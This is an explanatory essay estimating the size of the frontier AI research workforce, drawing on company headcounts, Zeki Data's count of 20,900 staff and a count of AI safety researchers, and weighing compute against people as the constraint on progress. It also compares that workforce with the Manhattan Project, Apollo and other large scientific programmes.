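# How many people do frontier AGI research, and whether a shortage of researchers limits progress

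## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Palazzolo, in *Why Meta Should Give Up on Superintelligence*, describes it as AI that can handle most of the economic work people do, which, taken literally, includes physical labour. The few companies that pursue AGI use their own definitions. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory whose general-purpose models are among the most capable at a given date, so the list changes as new models come out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, put five laboratories at the frontier of AI computing power in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The research staffs of such companies number in the thousands, and it is unclear whether more researchers would speed up their progress or whether something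 else limits it.

The companies' conduct supports both answers. They offer individual researchers tens of millions of dollars, which suggests a shortage of people. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disputed many of the reported figures but acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Yet researchers at the same companies complain that they lack computing power. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a longtime employee who had left to found a company, to work on projects including Gemini, its most powerful AI technology. Less than two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. This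 timing does not prove that the cut caused his departure.

### Counting people and computing power

Research staff are the research scientists, research engineers and similar technical employees who develop models. The term excludes sales, support and management. Companies use different definitions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "researcher" for any member of the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects. Two companies' headcounts are therefore hard to compare unless we know whom each company counts.

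Analysts add up part-time and full-time effort in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each spend half the year on a project make one FTE. OpenAI has started to count the work of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, in a similar-looking unit called the agent-workday. One agent-workday is eight hours of running time. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agent-workdays can't simply be added to FTEs because they measure how long the software ran, regardless of what it produced.

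Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Experimental compute is the part used for research experiments, rather than for final training runs (the runs that produce the models a company releases) or for serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the estimated share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

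The remainder pays for generating artificial training data and training models that are never released, as well as for experiments. The figures measure money spent, and are a less reliable guide to calculations performed, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while staff debug or wait between runs, than during a final run. Even so, a researcher who asks for more compute is usually asking for a share of this remainder, which is larger than the spending on final runs and hard to estimate from it.

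### How a frontier model improves

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data or score well on set tasks. A new model is better than the last because the developer used more compute or because someone found a better way to train it.

1. **An idea.** A researcher proposes a change to the model's design, its data or its training procedure. This takes people and almost no compute. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, questioned eight researchers, and their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses is vital and quick compared with the coding and debugging that follow.
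2. **Small experiments.** The researcher writes code for the change and trains small models with and without it. People's time is the main cost. The five researchers interviewed in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) noted that coding time typically limits experiments of this size.
3. **Larger experiments.** Success on a small model does not guarantee success on a large one, and some methods work only at scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human ratings of a model's answers, which may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. These tests consume compute and calendar time, because a run that needs three weeks on the available chips needs three weeks however many people are watching.
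4. **The training run.** Engineers combine the changes that survived and train the full model. The run ties up a large block of compute for its whole length, while a staff of engineers looks out for bugs and unsafe behaviour.
5. **Further training and tests.** The developer trains the model again on narrower tasks, measures what it can do and checks its safety. All three inputs matter. One interviewee in 2024 thought that talent limited this kind of training more than compute did, but the remark predates reasoning models, which take time to think before they answer and whose further training has become a central part of frontier work.

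The steps form a loop. A failed run sends people back to the code, and a surprising result becomes the next idea. OpenAI stresses that a failure at any point can constrain the entire loop, so the busiest step may not be the slowest. It sorts its work into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Until recently, people did most of the work in every phase except "run", which is done mainly by machines and can take up most of the calendar time.

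Both sets of interviews are also two years old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. People presumably spend considerably fewer hours typing in the second step now than when Owen's interviewees described it.

What comes out of the loop is algorithmic progress: improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. Researchers express it through a quantity that they call effective compute:

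effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method reaches the same level of capability with a quarter of the compute, the efficiency gain is 4×. A laboratory that adopts the method and also doubles its hardware has eight times as much effective compute. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10× a year for the efficiency gain, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, but acknowledges that the evidence is shoddy. It also calls the name "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer, since much of the gain probably comes from better training data. A shortage of researchers or experimental compute would directly slow efficiency gains, but would have much less effect on growth from building larger data centres.

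### Average and marginal shortages

The binding constraint on progress is the input that would speed progress most if we added one more unit of it and held the others fixed. When people talk about a shortage, they often mean the total amount instead. For example, Fortune (2025) explained Meta's recruiting trouble partly by the small number of top AI researchers in existence. That explanation could be true even if one more such researcher would change very little.

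If a laboratory has 10 researchers who can each prepare one experiment a month, but only enough compute to run 5, then 5 experiments are left waiting each month. An eleventh researcher would lengthen the queue without adding results, while compute for one more experiment would produce a sixth result. Compute is therefore short at the margin, even though no experiments would run without the researchers.

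Now suppose 7 of the 10 researchers leave and the compute stays the same. The remaining 3 prepare 3 experiments a month, all of which run, and capacity for 2 more goes unused. More compute would not raise the monthly total, but a fourth researcher would raise it from 3 to 4. Output per researcher has risen from half an experiment a month to one, even though the laboratory now has too few researchers. High output per researcher therefore doesn't show that a laboratory has enough people.

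The example simplifies in two ways. It ignores that real researchers can partly make up for missing compute, for instance by finding a smaller test that answers the same question. Economic models address how far they can do so. The example also treats all researchers and all experiments as alike. In the first laboratory, 10 proposals compete for 5 places, so somebody has to choose. Research taste is skill at judging which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing; Anthropic also counts knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. A newcomer with unusually good taste could add a great deal by changing which 5 experiments run, even though the laboratory already has more proposals than it can run.

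Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers helps little because they get insights from the same two. The numbers are invented, and the essay gives other reasons for high pay, such as the trade secrets that researchers take to a new employer. But the reasoning resolves much of the puzzle about Shazeer. When compute is scarce, a mistaken experiment is a greater loss, so good judgement is worth more. Laboratories can therefore make huge offers to a few people even when compute is short for everyone, and the offers alone don't show whether researchers or compute limit progress.

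### Four candidate constraints

If the *number of researchers* were the binding constraint on progress, we would expect to find chips idle or running work of little value while many promising ideas went untested because nobody had time to code them. Hiring many competent people would visibly speed up progress, and pay would rise for all research staff. If the shortage were one of *quality*, pay would rise steeply at the top and much less below it, and groups with equal headcounts and compute would get persistently different results depending on who chose their experiments.

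*Coordination* would be the problem if there were enough good people but they combined their efforts poorly. Output per person would fall as groups grew, and rival companies would use compute to make the same discoveries. One of Forethought's interviewees said this could happen inside a company when people create work for one another, for example by reviewing each other's code changes, until adding engineers slows a project down. A compute shortage could also leave researchers waiting half their time, but a coordination problem would ease after a reorganisation, or after rivals shared their results, without any new chips. In a small example from OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers got help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

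If progress were limited by a lack of *ideas*, adding more of everything else would bring disappointing returns. Developers with very different budgets would stall at about the same level, then move forward together once one found a new method and the others copied it. Anthropic holds that ideas as big as the Transformer (the network design beneath current language models) arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, ideas would seldom be the constraint in a given month, though they could be over a decade. Anthropic thinks it possible but unlikely that further progress will require replacing the Transformer. The company sells systems that are good at incremental work, so its confidence on this point should carry somewhat less weight.

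If *compute* were the constraint, experiments that were ready to run would wait for chips, teams would fight over allocations, and researchers would do better work after moving to a laboratory with more compute. The first two have been reported. One of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Hindustan Times describes Google researchers as fiercely divided over who should get computing resources, and reports that the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation.

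The same article says that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips rose 60 percent in a year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers compete with researchers for chips. Anthropic's scramble for compute in the spring of 2026, for example, followed the unexpected success of Claude Code, a commercial product. OpenAI's figures from August 2026 are more directly about research. In the week after new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if experiments were waiting for compute, though any company that pays for chips will try to keep them busy.

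### Whose constraint, and over what period

A laboratory that hires ten people from a rival eases its own shortage but not the field's. Compute works the same way in the short run. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, the deal transferred existing capacity. The constraint can also differ between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Compute could easily be the binding constraint for those two even if it were not for Anthropic.

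The field can change little about either input in a year, since data centres take years to build and researchers take years to train. An individual company can shift much faster. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of that compute will serve customers. But if the laboratory with 10 researchers tripled its capacity from 5 experiments to 15, it would have more capacity than its staff could use, and its binding constraint would switch from compute to people within a year.

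Over a decade both supplies can grow, and other limits start to matter. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson argues from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Physical construction may be harder. Epoch AI calculates that the worldwide buildout would have to accelerate for frontier models to keep growing at their present rate, with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year. Researchers' work is also changing as agents take over more of it. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and thinks compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

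## How many people work at the frontier

The oldest systematic counts of work on AGI are counts of projects. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, searched openly published material and found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 in 37 countries, but nearly all of this 60 percent increase came from a broader search. For the second survey the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, where programmers publish code, and they followed up suggestions from readers of the first. When they recounted 2017 in the same way, they found 70 projects. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had started, a net increase of two.

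Even the 72 is a lower bound, as GCRI acknowledges, because this kind of search can't find a project that publishes nothing. It is also a poor guide to how many people were at work, since the largest project had over 100 times as many people as the smallest, and many of the projects were small private companies. The researchers found no large government project, civil or military, though they could not have found a secret one. If the picture is still roughly right, most people who work at the frontier work for companies.

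### Company totals

Anthropic's total headcount is the best documented. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which takes the number from the registration filing for Anthropic's public share sale. It had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024, according to *Mỹ*, a report on the sale in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

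The evidence for OpenAI's headcount is weaker. The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays a Financial Times report from March 2026 that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If OpenAI then hired at an even pace to meet that target, it had a little under 7,000 employees when Anthropic had 5,300. But OpenAI may have hired more slowly than planned, and the March figure is the latest one reported.

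The available totals for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, come largely from market-research firms, which sell estimates of company size and rarely publish their methods. They estimated that it had about 6,700 employees in the autumn of 2025. There is good reason to be wary of this figure, because firms of the same kind put OpenAI at about 7,400 at that time, and half a year later the Financial Times reported 4,500. OpenAI was hiring fast in those months, so the two figures can't both be right. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. DeepMind's real total in 2025 could have been close to 6,700 or a couple of thousand lower.

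Less is known about the other developers. In autumn 2025, the latest staff estimates for Meta's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek were all below the roughly 2,300 employees that market-research firms gave for Anthropic. There were too few estimates to show a trend, and all three organisations may have changed a good deal since. Epoch AI's public database of staff counts does not cover Alibaba, one of China's leading developers, because so little data is available. Any worldwide total is therefore likely to be least accurate for China.

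Epoch AI takes its counts from company statements and established news outlets, and tries to include only full-time, permanent staff. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains that each record is labeled as covering the full company, its main AI division, a single division or role, or contractors. Each record also has a confidence rating. "Confident" means a specific figure from a primary or official source, and "likely" means a credible news report that draws on insiders. By these standards, Anthropic's count of 5,300 would be rated confident and OpenAI's count of 4,500 likely.

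Even a figure given with confidence can measure something slightly different from what a reader expects. One example record from You and colleagues puts OpenAI's staff at 52 in 2016, based on its nonprofit's tax form. The form asks for everyone employed during the calendar year, so the total would include someone who left in March, but the database dates it to 31 December. This hardly matters with 52 people, but at a company that more than doubles in a year, a total from spring can be badly out of date by autumn.

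### Why totals mislead

Many of these employees do no research. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises a report by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, based on internal employment records. Technical employees made up 56 percent of the company's staff, down from 61 percent a year earlier, because sales, finance and recruitment had grown faster. For 5,300 employees, that share is about 3,000 people. This figure is better treated as an upper limit on the number of researchers, since technical staff also include people who build products and keep internal systems running.

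The falling share of technical staff is compatible with very fast technical hiring. If Anthropic's whole workforce tripled over the year, its technical staff grew 2.75-fold and everyone else about 3.4-fold. The technical staff also became more senior on average. According to Financial Express, junior employees fell from 21 percent of the technical departments in early 2025 to 14 percent in 2026.

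Job postings suggest that total staff will become an even worse guide to the number of researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the jobs open at the leading laboratories in early March 2026. Sales and related work accounted for 31 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year before. Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping customers use the models, which are easy to miscount as research engineering. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

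OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of its list, so the whole list had about 700 posts, of which about 50 were in research. If OpenAI fills its 3,500 planned jobs in the same proportions, about 250 of them will go to researchers. The true number is probably higher, because companies presumably approach the researchers they want most without advertising, and some of the engineers would also count as research staff on the definition used here. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one advertisement for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or to none, so the estimate is rough. Even so, most of the planned jobs are outside research.

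Some labs belong to much larger companies, which makes their staff harder to count. Google had about 186,000 employees in 2025, nearly all of them outside DeepMind. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which had 22,000 employees when its shares began trading in June 2026, according to Tiền Phong, including the people who build its rockets and satellites. Epoch AI therefore counts the staff of the main AI division where one exists. These counts are usable but still not comparable with OpenAI's. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so DeepMind doesn't need many of the support staff included in OpenAI's total. A count of DeepMind's staff also leaves out anyone who does AI research elsewhere in Google.

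Companies also differ in which work they outsource, so the same job can count towards one company's headcount but not another's. Developers need people to write examples for models to learn from and to rate the models' answers. In March 2026 xAI advertised 27 such posts, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had none dedicated to this work. Denain and Hutcheson think the other laboratories tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly.

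### Research roles at ten companies

A count by role avoids most of these difficulties. In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British firm that sells workforce data, used public information to count 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. It shared the analysis exclusively with the magazine Fortune, which reported it in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki benefits from the publicity, and nobody can check its total without the underlying records. Still, its count is the closest thing to a census of frontier research staff.

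Zeki counts scientists and engineers who do research, applied scientists, engineers who specialise in machine learning or deep learning, and anyone with the title "member of technical staff". It leaves out interns, executives and other managers, non-technical employees, and people who deal with customers. This is close to the definition of research staff used here, but it includes some engineers who never work on training models, because some laboratories give the title "member of technical staff" to many kinds of engineers. Leaving out managers may also exclude the people who most shape the research. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini until he left Google in June 2026, might well have counted as a manager.

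Nolan cautions that the analysis may undercount because it relies on public information. It misses employees who keep no public profile and may miss recent hires who have not updated theirs. It also covers only ten companies, so it leaves out people with the same skills at start-ups outside those ten. Several well-known researchers, for example, have left DeepMind to found companies, among them David Silver, whose London start-up Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

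Other errors push the number up. People who have changed jobs without updating their profiles may still appear at their old company. Data firms can also overestimate, as the market-research figures for OpenAI were probably thousands too high. Nolan's article doesn't list all ten companies, and if they include a large company such as Microsoft or Nvidia, some of the 20,900 may be machine-learning engineers whose work has little to do with frontier models.

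A crude check suggests the total is roughly the right size. Anthropic has about 3,000 technical staff. If the technical share is also 56 percent at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI kept to its hiring plan, the three together have about 10,600. That leaves about 10,300 for the other seven companies, or nearly 1,500 each, which is plausible if they include companies like Meta. But two of the three figures in this sum are shaky, so the total could still be off by several thousand.

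Zeki also estimated that, since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at DeepMind. At those rates, headcount doubles about every year at OpenAI, every nine months at Anthropic and every three years at DeepMind.

The growth rates differ partly because the companies started at different sizes. A laboratory with 100 researchers that grows by 152 percent adds 152 people, while one with 2,000 that grows by 27 percent adds 540. DeepMind's rate also depends on whether Zeki's 2022 figure includes the staff of Google Brain, a second large laboratory that Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. If it doesn't, part of the 27 percent growth comes from the merger rather than new hires. Either way, DeepMind is still growing, with about two people joining in these roles for every one who leaves.

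There is some independent support for Zeki's figure of 152 percent a year for Anthropic. The company grew from fewer than 1,000 employees to 5,300 in 21 months, or about 160 percent a year or more. This covers a shorter period and all kinds of staff, and technical staff should have grown a little more slowly than the whole. Nolan also gives a growth rate of 23 percent a year for research and engineering hiring across the sector. Subtracting this from the companies' rates would not show how much faster they grew than the field, because hiring counts the people who join in a year and headcount counts everyone employed.

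### What share of all researchers this is

The world has on the order of 10 million researchers across all fields, according to statistics compiled by UNESCO. Zeki's 20,900 would be about 0.2 percent of them. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because official statistics usually count full-time equivalents while Zeki counts individuals, and some of Zeki's engineers might not officially qualify as researchers. These differences do not affect the conclusion much. Even if Zeki had missed half of the people it was looking for, the share would be about 0.4 percent.

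The 20,900 are not a subset of the people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, though both groups work in the same field. Many conference papers come from students and academics who have never worked at a frontier developer, while many frontier staff publish little or nothing. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, notes that DeepMind, once known for its openness, has introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers. A conference with 20,000 authors would give a ratio of about one to one even if nobody belonged to both groups. Calculating a proper share would require matching names, and the result would depend on how much the companies let their staff publish as well as how many staff they have.

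The share is far larger within a company. Up to 56 percent of Anthropic's employees could be research staff, but that figure includes technical employees who work on products and internal systems, so the real share is lower. Zeki's figures for individual companies would show the actual share, but Fortune reported only their growth rates.

Far fewer people work on AI safety. A September 2025 estimate put technical AI safety research at about 600 FTEs, up from roughly 300 in 2022. This research includes studying what happens inside models and testing them for dangerous abilities. Policy, governance and advocacy accounted for about 500 more FTEs. The 600 technical FTEs equal 2.9 percent of 20,900, which could be read as 3 percent of frontier researchers working on safety.

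That statement would be wrong, because most of the 600 do not work at frontier developers. They work at universities, nonprofits, start-ups and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which accounted for 50. The estimate includes 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in all. Those 90 are equal to 0.4 percent of Zeki's total, which probably includes most of them, so the 600 and Zeki's group overlap, but neither contains the other.

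The numerator is also uncertain. It came from a list of about 70 organisations, with staff numbers estimated mainly from their websites. The list put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, at 10 FTEs, but a member of the group replied that 18 would be closer. Apart Research, a small nonprofit, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The method misses academics who work on safety without advertising it, and it probably misses much of the work in China. The two counts are also eleven months apart. If technical safety staff kept growing at the estimated 21 percent a year, they numbered about 710 by August 2026, which would raise the ratio to 3.4 percent.

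For every person in technical AI safety worldwide, there are perhaps 30 in research and advanced engineering at the ten companies. An error of a factor of two would not be surprising, so the ratio is useful only for comparing sizes. The growth rates may be more informative. Doubling in three years means growing about 26 percent a year, which is close to DeepMind's pace and far below that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

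### Do only a few hundred people matter?

Some people in the industry think that most of the 20,900 people in Zeki's total make little difference and that progress depends on a tiny elite. An elite of 300 would be 1.4 percent of that total. The best-known remark of this kind comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but it is often misread.

*Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) describes an August 2025 CNBC interview in which Altman said that companies were competing intensely for "a very small number of people". The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked how small the group was and what its members knew that others didn't. Altman replied that "the bet, the hope" was that they could discover the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said there would be a handful of such ideas and a "medium-sized handful of people" who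 could work them out.

He was explaining why companies pay what they do when they bid for a group of perhaps dozens of people. But he thought many more people could do such work than is generally believed, probably many thousands whom companies could find and tens or hundreds of thousands in the world. Some companies, he said, had decided to go after "a few shiny names".

None of these figures came from a count, and Altman was not a neutral observer. Two months earlier he had said that Meta was making enormous offers to many people on his team. The head of a company that is losing top researchers has a motive to say that many others could replace them. But he also has a motive to flatter those who stayed, and Altman didn't do that. His larger estimate deserves to be taken as seriously as the phrase that became the headline.

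Lists of contributors offer a partial test of whether small groups make the big advances. The paper that introduced AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 34 named authors, and two of the people behind the system shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That fits the idea that a few dozen people can be enough for a breakthrough. But AlphaFold2 is a specialised system, and a general-purpose model needs staff at every stage from the first small experiments to the further training.

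An author list at best records who received credit. It may omit engineers who kept the chips running and include people who contributed little. Most importantly, it doesn't show who could have been replaced. The AlphaFold2 paper has 34 authors, but nobody knows how many other people could have done the work with the same data, computing power and years of support. If Altman's larger estimate is right, there may have been many.

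Nolan makes a more careful claim, that a relatively small group has the *experience* to train and improve frontier models. This is easier to believe. Ability may be fairly common, but people can learn to run a frontier training run only where one takes place, and few companies can afford one. A shortage of experienced people would then result partly from how few organisations have the compute for such runs. It would also shrink as those organisations grow. A laboratory that doubles its research staff every year quickly adds to the number of experienced people, provided that the newcomers get to work on frontier runs.

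The main counts appear together below. Several of the groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added.

| Who is counted | Count | Date and origin | Share or caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI projects visible in open sources | 72 projects | 2020, GCRI | Projects, not people; a lower bound |
| All employees of OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026, The Indian Express | From unnamed sources; 8,000 planned by the end of 2026 |
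| All employees of Google DeepMind | About 6,700 | Autumn 2025, market-research estimates | Similar estimates for OpenAI were probably far too high |
| All employees of Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 2026, EconoTimes | From a registration filing |
| Technical employees of Anthropic | About 3,000 | 2026, calculated from EconoTimes and Financial Express | 56% of its staff; a ceiling on its research staff |
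| Research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies | 20,900 | August 2026, Zeki Data as reported by Nolan | About 0.2% of the world's researchers |
| Technical AI safety researchers, all organisations | About 600 FTEs | September 2025, estimate from a list of organisations | Equal to about 3% of the 20,900, but mostly different people |
| People capable of discoveries that lead to superintelligence | Many thousands within reach, perhaps hundreds of thousands in the world | August 2025, Altman as reported by Ma | A guess, not a count |

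## How the workforce compares with other large scientific programmes

The 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten AI companies are far fewer than the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. In 1965 NASA and its contractors employed 411,000 people, nearly 20 times as many. But most of them were neither scientists nor engineers, and the gap is much smaller when we compare similar jobs.

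### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb was still mostly a theory in late 1942. The workforce of the Manhattan Project's contractors peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to monthly figures from a once-secret project report cited in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a similar peak of about 130,000.

Other accounts use a much larger number. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a figure of well over 600,000 people. This is probably the total number of hires, which Wellerstein reads off a chart as about 610,000 by the end of 1946. That total counts a job again each time a new person filled it, and turnover was common. At Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced plutonium, an average of 20 percent of the construction workers left every month. Wellerstein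 estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The peak is the better figure to compare with a count of AI staff, since both describe a single date.

Very few of the 125,310 did research. Most built or ran the huge plants at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Atomic Archive compares the project's operation to that of a large construction company. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most, according to Wellerstein, which is under 2 percent of the peak workforce. Some of them weren't scientists, and many scientists worked elsewhere, including in university laboratories from Columbia to Berkeley. The monthly figures are broken down by site and by construction or operation, so they don't show how many people did research. Still, to match frontier AI today, the project would have needed about ten times as many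 researchers as Los Alamos had staff, which seems unlikely.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress, converts this to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so it would be about $33 billion today. In its most expensive year, the project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP.

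### Apollo

Apollo's workforce is harder to isolate because NASA ran other programmes at the same time. NASA's historical data book (NASA, 2023) gives yearly totals for the whole agency. Employment grew from 46,700 in 1960 to 411,000 in June 1965, when 34,300 people worked for NASA itself and the rest worked for contractors. Crewed spaceflight, which included the smaller Gemini programme as well as Apollo, accounted for 69 percent of the total, or about 285,000 people. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a slightly higher peak of 433,000 for the agency, its contractors and universities together.

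Scientists and engineers made up about a fifth of the workforce in 1965. Their number peaked a year later at 91,700, of whom about 63,000 worked on crewed flight. NASA as a whole had 4.4 times as many scientists and engineers as the AI companies have staff (20,900), and crewed flight had 3 times as many. Even the ratio of 3 may be too high, because NASA's category presumably includes many engineers who tested or manufactured parts and did nothing we would call research. Construction made up a smaller share of the total than it did in the Manhattan Project. About 52,000 people built facilities or supplied materials for them in 1965.

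The number of scientists and engineers in NASA's workforce rose by 80 percent in the year to June 1962, its fastest growth of the decade. By Zeki's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown even faster since 2022, though both started from a much smaller base. NASA's workforce later shrank almost as quickly as it had grown. By June 1968, a year before the first Moon landing, 165,000 of the 411,000 jobs had gone because most of the development work was over.

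Estimates of Apollo's cost vary by a factor of two. Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973, which is $98 billion in 2008 dollars and roughly $150 billion now. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and converts it to $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The difference comes partly from the larger starting figure and partly from the Planetary Society's use of a price index for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than prices in general. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, also scaled the same $25.8 billion by its share of GDP, which gave $641 billion in 2019 dollars.

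Comparing spending as a share of GDP avoids having to choose a price index. Stine puts Apollo's peak at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Berg and Ho (2025) give 0.8 percent for all of NASA in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

### Smaller programmes, and the comparison as a whole

Some large scientific programmes have needed far fewer people. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, employs roughly 2,700 people, and its machines are also used by more than 12,000 visiting scientists and engineers paid by universities and institutes elsewhere. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, credited about 2,800 contributors and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

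Investment by the largest technology companies is the closest equivalent to a programme budget for frontier AI. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion during the year, and later plans were higher. Berg and Ho's conversions imply a US GDP of about $30 trillion, so $725 billion is about 2.4 percent of GDP, three times NASA's peak share.

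| Programme | Staff at peak | Scientists and engineers | Duration | Cost in today's dollars | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 (1944) | No total; Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most | 1942–1946 | About $33 billion | 0.4% of US GDP in the peak year |
| Apollo | 411,000 for all of NASA (1965); about 285,000 on crewed flight | 91,700 for all of NASA (1966); about 63,000 on crewed flight | 1960–1973 | $150 billion to $309 billion | 0.4% in the peak year; 0.8% for all of NASA |
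| CERN | About 2,700 employees and over 12,000 visiting users | Most of the users | Since 1954 | Roughly $1.5 billion a year | Under 0.01% of its members' GDP |
| Human Genome Project | About 2,800 contributors over the whole project | Nearly all | 1990–2003 | Roughly $6 billion | Under 0.01% of US GDP a year |
| Frontier AI, research staff only | 20,900 at ten companies (2026) | Nearly all, by definition | No fixed end | $725 billion planned by four companies for 2026 alone | About 2.4% of US GDP |

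The last row combines two different groups of companies, and much of the $725 billion has little to do with research.

### Counting AI's builders and manufacturers

The totals for NASA and the Manhattan Project include construction workers, but the total for AI does not. A fair comparison of whole workforces has to add to the AI total the people who make the chips, build the data centres and prepare the training data.

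Adding just the chip industry makes the AI workforce much larger. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, roughly three-quarters of them in research and development. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, had more than 80,000. Together they employed nearly as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, although TSMC also makes chips for phones and many other products.

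Builders and data workers are harder to count. Construction crews work for many subcontractors and move on when a site is finished, and many of the people who write or rate training examples work part-time. We can instead estimate their number roughly from spending. NASA's appropriation for 1965 was $5.25 billion, or about $12,800 for each of the 411,000 workers. At the Planetary Society's conversion rate, that is around $150,000 today. If AI investment per worker were the same, $725 billion would support nearly 5 million jobs.

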